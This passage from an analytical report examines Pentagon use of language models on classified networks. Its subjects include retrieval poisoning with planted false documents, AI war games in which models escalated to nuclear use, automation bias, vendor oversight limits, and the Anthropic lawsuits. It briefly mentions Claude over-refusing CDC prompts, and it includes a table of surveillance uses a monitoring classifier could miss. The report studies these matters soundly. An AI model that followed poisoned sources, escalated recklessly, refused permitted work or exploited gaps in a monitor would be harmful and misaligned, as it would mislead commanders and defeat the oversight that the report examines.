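| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

The models usually gave the answer in the false document. GPT-5.4 found at least one relevant true record every time, but it searched less once it had seen an easy answer, making 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post made it less persuasive, but GPT-5.4 still answered only 35 of 100 questions correctly.

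GPT-5.4 did much better when the researchers put all the relevant records in its prompt, answering 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the false document. So when an analyst has only forty reports, it is probably safer to give the model all of them than to let it search and decide when to stop. A general reminder to verify evidence also raised the score from 12 to 28, and specific advice to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67.

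These numbers probably overstate the danger for a headquarters. The models are older or smaller than the best current ones, and each false document answered the exact question the model would receive, which an adversary who plants a report seldom knows in advance. But outdated records can also mislead a model. An old assessment that calls a building a barracks is just as direct, and the newer evidence may be scattered across several records.

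### Forecasts and war games

In the port example, the model also had to judge how likely the frigates were to sail. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The best AI systems now forecast public questions about as well as the best people. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie on a separate set of questions from May to August.

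These contests use precise questions whose answers become public within months, whereas a military staff may never find out why a foreign navy refuelled its ships. The contestants are also whole forecasting systems, which can usually search the news, while a model on SIPRNet depends on the information people have brought onto the network.

An opponent's intentions are harder to forecast, because the opponent may be trying to mislead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models predicted the rival's next move before choosing their own. In games without a deadline, their predictions were off by an average of 85 to 149 points on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000. Payne considers these predictions generally accurate.

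The predictions failed badly in some games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for many turns, and its rivals predicted that it would stay restrained. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat on the turn when GPT-5.2 struck. Human intelligence services have made the same kind of mistake, so a model that staff use to catch analysts' errors could repeat them instead.

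The models played aggressively. Each used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The game may have encouraged this, since every match had a winner and the models played leaders rather than advisers.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler format, giving eight models short scenarios with a fixed list of options. Each question was asked five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and most of these choices were threats. The rates are not comparable with those from Payne's games, which gave models many turns to escalate.

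For a staff, the more useful finding is that all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows variation, so a military system could be made more consistent, but that would not necessarily make its answers better. A headquarters that asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which suggests that a country's name can change the advice.

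### Exercises with military staff

The Air Force has published the most favourable numbers. In its DASH experiments, software developers and staff officers test planning tools together. In the first experiment, new tools sped up a staff's decisions sevenfold, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*.

In the second experiment, the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that they were about as accurate as people, and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two suppliers each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 30% of 6,000 were invalid, the staff would have to find 1,800 bad ones. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people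 would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The third experiment's results look better still. The U.S. Air Force reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of these were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said his team saw no hallucinations.

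However, the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tools (97%) against people in general (48%). The task also involved fuel, timing and routes, which conventional planning software handles well. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how a language model would merge intelligence reports.

An Army brigade had a more mixed experience in a ten-day exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. *美陸軍測試 AI 戰術工具 大型語言模型難掌三維空間規劃* (何, 2026) relays a Breaking Defense interview with the commander, Col. Ryan Bell. His team had trained language models on military doctrine, but the models could not handle three-dimensional space and were poor at devising tactical plans. They did speed up paperwork. The brigade could send out a preliminary order within half an hour of receiving its own orders, and battalions finished their defence plans up to 72 hours early.

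AI also processed every one of the more than 25,000 reconnaissance reports the brigade received. The reports averaged nearly two a minute, day and night, so the staff could hardly have checked each one. Bell did not say how many the AI misread.

Experiments at the Army's staff college had similar results. Small Wars Journal reports that AI helped with text-heavy parts of mission analysis and made up for missing expertise, but that people had to check the realism and graphics and make the final judgment. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a related experiment in which language models helped a staff test its plans in a war game. After similar exercises at the Marine Corps staff college, War on the Rocks argued that results depend more on whether staffs change how they work than on the technology.

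Speed is easier to measure in an exercise than the quality of decisions. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of these tools on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored". *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on intelligence from public sources, found no paper that measured whether AI support led to more accurate or better-calibrated decisions.

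### Why small error rates add up

Suppose a brief contains 50 statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one statement does not make a mistake in another more likely. The chance that the whole brief is free of error is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of such briefs would be free of error, and the average brief would contain one mistake.

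| Chance that each statement is right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Checking against the sources can help a lot. If an analyst checks every statement and catches 80% of the mistakes, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of a brief with no mistakes rises to 82%. If she has time to check only ten statements, the chance rises to 45%, even if she catches every mistake in them. She should therefore choose the ten that would most affect the commander's decision.

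In practice, errors are not independent, because several statements often rest on the same source. Suppose the 50 statements come from ten reports, five from each, and the model either reads a report correctly and gets all five statements right or misreads it and gets all five wrong. If it misreads 2% of reports, 82% of briefs have no mistakes. The average is still one mistake per brief, but the mistakes come in groups of five.

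A group of errors can be more dangerous than a single one because the false statements support each other. If the model confuses two ships with similar names, it may give the wrong position, fuel state and sailing date, and all three will fit together. An analyst won't find the mistake by comparing the statements with one another, so she has to check them against the source report.

The calculation also covers only what the brief contains. A brief with 50 correct statements can still fail to mention that the crews are on leave.

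### Do people catch the mistakes?

Whether a wrong statement does harm depends on the reader. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Rejecting a combat system's correct output can kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that reading under stress and shot the aircraft down.

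Their study provides the most direct evidence on military users. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

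In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets did much better, but they still accepted about one in twelve wrong answers on a task where they could check the answer by eye.

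Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the researchers included cases in which a person's first answer already matched the advice. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the AI's advice.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in testing. That difference is sensible if the label is accurate. The department's label for a model is IL6 approval, which concerns data security, but a user could easily mistake it for evidence that the model's answers are reliable.

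West Point's training may not explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, volunteered for the study and took part three years after the public did. Experienced officers might do better or worse, and reading a fluent brief is very different from matching the shape of a wing. The experiment also did not measure whether people notice a machine's omissions, the models' most common failing in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test.

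Research outside the military gives some reason to hope that specialists will be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found it used online workers who were paid to do unfamiliar tasks and had little reason to be careful.

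But better models could make people less careful. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 links without finding a mistake may stop opening them.

### Sources and second opinions

Showing sources helps only if people use them. According to another review cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best designs get users to question an answer and check it for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen full of links could have the same effect by making a brief look well researched.

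An analyst who opens a cited link can check whether the report supports the model's statement, but not whether the report is true. In the *DRNOISE* experiment, a model could cite the false document accurately. The analyst also needs to see the reports that the model found but did not use, because the links don't include them.

A second model is not a reliable check on the first when both read the same documents, because their errors are not independent. If they were, two models that were each wrong in 2% of statements would both be wrong about the same statement only once in 2,500 times. But with the false document present, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 26% of questions and GPT-5.4 on 16%, so both must have been wrong on at least 58%. They usually gave the same false answer, and an analyst would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

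Comparing models is more useful for finding mistakes specific to one model, such as a poor translation. It might also reveal omissions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published the grades for every brief, so other researchers could check whether different models omit the same things.

Lauren Kahn told DefenseScoop that access to several models helps people see that these systems differ in accuracy and speed. She said the department must next train its staff to avoid automation bias.

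### What officials report

Officials' accounts describe how the tools feel to use. Emil Michael said that Maven users found Grok faster, and that those who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic". He did not describe a survey, and he had a reason to present the switch from Anthropic as a success. Users may also like a model that makes more mistakes if they don't notice them.

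The unnamed official who did four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home was comparing more than the two assistants themselves, because the unclassified portal also lacked connections to other software. The official wanted the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

Another official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, so that they learn the tools. Such a rule also increases the number of people who use AI without being able to judge its output, at least at first.

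*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that some early results in the armed services had fallen short of the hype.

### Tests that would settle the question

The most informative test would be a randomised trial with cleared analysts. The department could take past cases with known outcomes, ask each analyst to write a brief from the reports available at the time, and let a random half use the model. Reviewers who did not know which briefs involved AI would count the errors and omissions in each. The trial should use the department's own version of the model, with the usual search tools and time limits.

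Some of the cases should contain a false report, an outdated record or a deliberate mistake in the model's draft. The trial would then show how often analysts catch such problems, including facts that the model left out. The department could test whether links and second models help by giving them to only some of the analysts.

The final step would be to give the briefs to commanders and compare their decisions, because a better brief does not always lead to a better decision. Each brief should also include numerical probabilities, so reviewers can check whether events rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The model should answer each question several times.

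Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Even if errors were independent, reviewers would need to check about 300 statements, or six briefs of 50 statements each, without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Because errors come in groups, they would need to check more, and they would have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever the department replaced the model.

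## Who can see and limit what the models do there?

The Defense Department sees far more of what AI models do on its classified networks than anyone else. A model's maker sees only what its contract allows and its cleared staff can access, which may be nothing. Congress can ask questions, but in July 2026 a senator was still asking for the terms of the agreements.

### What the maker can see

The most detailed public evidence comes from one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in August. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read users' prompts, change the model or shut it down. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it.

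The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has only a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce the ban and could not directly see whether users followed it.

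A model's maker might still hear about a particular use from a business partner. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that in a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still cited the questioning as one reason in his memo justifying the action against Anthropic, so other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

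OpenAI says it has more access because its cleared staff work alongside the government and it runs its own monitoring inside the classified environment. But a cleared employee who discovered misuse could not describe the classified details to uncleared colleagues. If the executives who decide whether to end the contract have no clearance, they might have to act on a vague warning.

### Who owns the data and keeps the logs

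Under Section 5.2.3 of DISA's cloud security guide, the department keeps ownership of its data, and a provider may use that data only as the contract allows. An AI company therefore cannot train its next model on an analyst's questions unless its contract permits this. The department would have to grant that permission to carry out its reported plans to let companies train models on classified data.

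The contract also determines whether the maker's cleared staff may read users' conversations.

Several organisations could hold records of the same conversation with a model. The cloud host may log which account connected and when, the assistant may store the questions and answers, and the department may record what the user did on the workstation. DISA's guide has a section on workstation monitoring, which is part of the department's insider threat programme. Such a programme looks for people who steal or leak information. It would be less likely to flag an analyst who used a model for surveillance on a superior's orders, because that would be the analyst's assigned job.

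### OpenAI's published limits

OpenAI has published more of its contract than the other companies have of theirs. It lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

The contract language lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules. This wording does not add any requirement for human control beyond those rules.

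OpenAI's agreement originally prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March 2026, days after the agreement, OpenAI announced additional wording that bans intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including deliberate tracking with personal data the department has bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

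That exclusion also covers the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, one of the department's intelligence agencies, which has used Maven. The May release lists intelligence as one purpose of the agreements, so either OpenAI's models serve only other parts of the department or the company has since agreed to new terms.

OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Even if its classifiers can scan every prompt and answer inside the enclave, they would detect some violations much more easily than others.

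| Limit | What OpenAI could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No use by the department's intelligence agencies | Accounts that belong to those agencies | Answers that other users pass on to them |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans | Prompts with American names, addresses or phone numbers | The user's purpose, and how the department obtained the data |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | Software that repeatedly requests targets without a person typing | Whether a person approves each target before a weapon fires |
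| No high-stakes decisions that need human approval | Requests to approve or reject named people | Whether an official considers the answer or just signs it |

For example, an analyst might give the model purchased phone location data and ask which phones had been at both a naval base and a foreign consulate. Most of the phones could belong to Americans, but if the analyst was looking for a foreign spy, the department could argue that it was not deliberately tracking Americans. A classifier would receive the same phone numbers and coordinates whatever the analyst's purpose.

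OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract rules out. That restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection, but less of an obstacle for a system that chooses targets in a data centre and sends them to weapons over a network.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. It also says later changes in law or policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today. The published excerpt supports this for autonomous weapons, since it cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023. It cites the surveillance laws only by name and original year, so a government lawyer could argue that the contract means those laws as later amended.

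### What is known of the other companies' terms

Google's terms are known only from an April report in The Information, which said that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and had no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts these terms with OpenAI's, which let OpenAI keep "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

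Under the reported contract, Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including choosing targets) "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding ban. The sentence is also ambiguous. The oversight condition could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case domestic mass surveillance with human oversight would be acceptable.

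Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson called providing access to the company's commercial models under industry-standard terms a "responsible approach" to supporting national security.

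Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. Similar terms can still differ in important ways. For example, Google and OpenAI differ in the control they have over their filters. With several suppliers, the department could also move a task to whichever model has the fewest restrictions, so one company's strict terms may do little to limit the department.

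### The argument over "lawful operational use"

The May release says the companies' technology is for "lawful operational use". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Under such a provision, a company may not forbid any use the law permits.

The main argument for this standard is that commanders should decide how the models are used because they answer to military law and elected officials, whereas nobody elected an AI company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. No officer would want to call a company during a missile attack, but Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their limits.

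Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. If eight companies each had their own list of forbidden uses, the uncertainty would be worse, because staff would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

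The main argument against the standard is that the law has gaps. Warren points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". A file with the movements of a million phones was of limited use when analysts had to go through it by hand. A model could help turn it into a profile of each owner, and buying the file would be as legal as before.

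The department also sets some of the limits itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons is a policy it can rewrite without a vote in Congress. On a classified network, the department's lawyers will usually decide whether a use is lawful. People under surveillance can rarely challenge that decision in court, because they do not know about it.

A use can also be lawful but beyond what a model can do reliably, which was Anthropic's stated reason for excluding lethal autonomous warfare. The maker may know more than the department about how its model fails, although the department can run its own tests.

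The case for "lawful use" is strongest for individual operations, and there the two sides were closer than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wanted to exclude two categories of use in advance, which would not let a company block a mission outside those categories. But somebody would still have to interpret the limits in unclear cases, and the department did not want Anthropic to do so.

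### The Anthropic dispute

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had worked under both bans until then, and its security agency had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

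On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic is the first American company to receive the label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

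The department used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, on the department's sensitive computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
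| Did the department punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Latest known position | The government's appeal against an earlier, temporary order was still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still undecided on 20 November |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair process. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company had no access to the deployed model. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic. Judge Lin thought the government's own conduct undermined even that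 argument, since Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract on 4 March, after the label had taken effect, and written, "I think we are very close here."

The majority in Washington thought the label was reasonable because Anthropic had refused to allow the two uses. Reuters quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Such a failure would not necessarily require Anthropic to have remote access, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The agency was not using Claude Gov, the version Anthropic had adapted for government work.

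Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability alone cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic, since the models of all eight companies in the May agreements are also unpredictable.

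The San Francisco ruling let military contractors do other business with Anthropic and blocked the president's government-wide ban. The Washington ruling leaves the second label in force, so the department can still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. The department has already moved its classified work to other models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case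 Next?*).

Until then, a company that wants limits in its contract risks losing other business as well as that contract. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### The department's own checks

The department can check a model before anyone uses it. The San Francisco court found that the department and outside cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They gave each version prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The tests could reveal hidden biases or frequent refusals, but not how people would later use the model.

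The main rule for weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing and a legal review, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons. Because it does not define "appropriate", the department can treat a missile defence system differently from an armed drone, but violations are also hard to identify. For example, one description of planning with Maven implies that an officer would approve a strike every 14 seconds, and the directive sets no minimum time for judging whether that is too fast.

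The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may not apply to much of what language models do. An assistant that summarises reports for a targeting team is not a weapon, though its summary could determine which building the team attacks. Fudan University notes that the department may never buy such a tool as a weapon, even if the tool greatly influences the use of force.

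At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Michael said the department's policy on autonomous weapons, set out in the directive, "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities and lessons from the Iran war. Senator Joni Ernst worried that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. The administration had just asked to raise the budget of one group working on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion. An update could close gaps in the directive or relax its requirements.

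Lawyers can review a planned strike or surveillance programme, and inspectors can investigate afterwards, but both need records. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, an investigator would want to know which reports the model had retrieved, whether they were out of date, how the model had affected the ranking of targets, and how long the reviewer had looked at the result. The investigator could not learn any of this from a log showing only that an officer clicked "approve".

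Fudan University's analysis suggests that the department specify which tasks require a full log of inputs and outputs, register every change to a model's safety settings, and have independent auditors examine some uses on classified networks. These rules would be especially useful for Google's models if the company changes its filters on request, because investigators could see who had asked for a change and why.

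The weakness of all these checks is that the department is supervising itself while its leaders press for speed. Hegseth's January memo titles its section on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". OpenAI says the department also plans a working group with AI companies and cloud providers to discuss privacy and new capabilities. The group could be useful, but its only members would be the department and its suppliers.

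### Congress and the public

Warren sent Hegseth ten questions about the agreements on 6 July 2026. She had written to him in March as well, and she complained that the department had still provided no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. Her most important questions were:

- What is the full language of each of the eight contracts, and do the terms differ?
- Did any company get terms that the department had refused to offer Anthropic?
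- Does the department use AI in any military context without human oversight, or plan to?
- How does it check targeting information that AI has generated?
- Does it use AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data it has bought?
- Do the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance"?
- How does it compare the accuracy of different companies' models?

Answers to the first two questions would show whether the companies' public descriptions of their limits match what they signed. The question about incidental surveillance addresses the weakest part of OpenAI's wording, which bans only intentional surveillance.

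Warren asked that the answers be unclassified as far as possible. The department could give classified answers, which would inform Congress but not the public. It could also reply in general terms, since a letter from one senator does not compel it to hand over a contract. A committee has stronger tools, including subpoenas and control over funding.

Congress may learn little even when the law requires the Pentagon to inform it. Under Section 3252, the defence secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available before he excludes a supplier, and must notify certain congressional committees when he does. Hegseth notified the committees about Anthropic, but his letters did not describe any alternatives the department had considered.

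Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI, and that without new laws, companies' contracts could still have loopholes. Congress could address the main gaps in the annual defence authorisation bill, for example by restricting AI analysis of purchased data about Americans or by requiring logs whenever a model is used to help choose a target. These rules would bind the department whichever company's model it used, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them.

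The public relies mainly on leaks and lawsuits to learn what the models do on these networks. The account of what Anthropic could see became public because the company sued, and the government disclosed Grok's role in Maven while defending a data centre in an environmental case.
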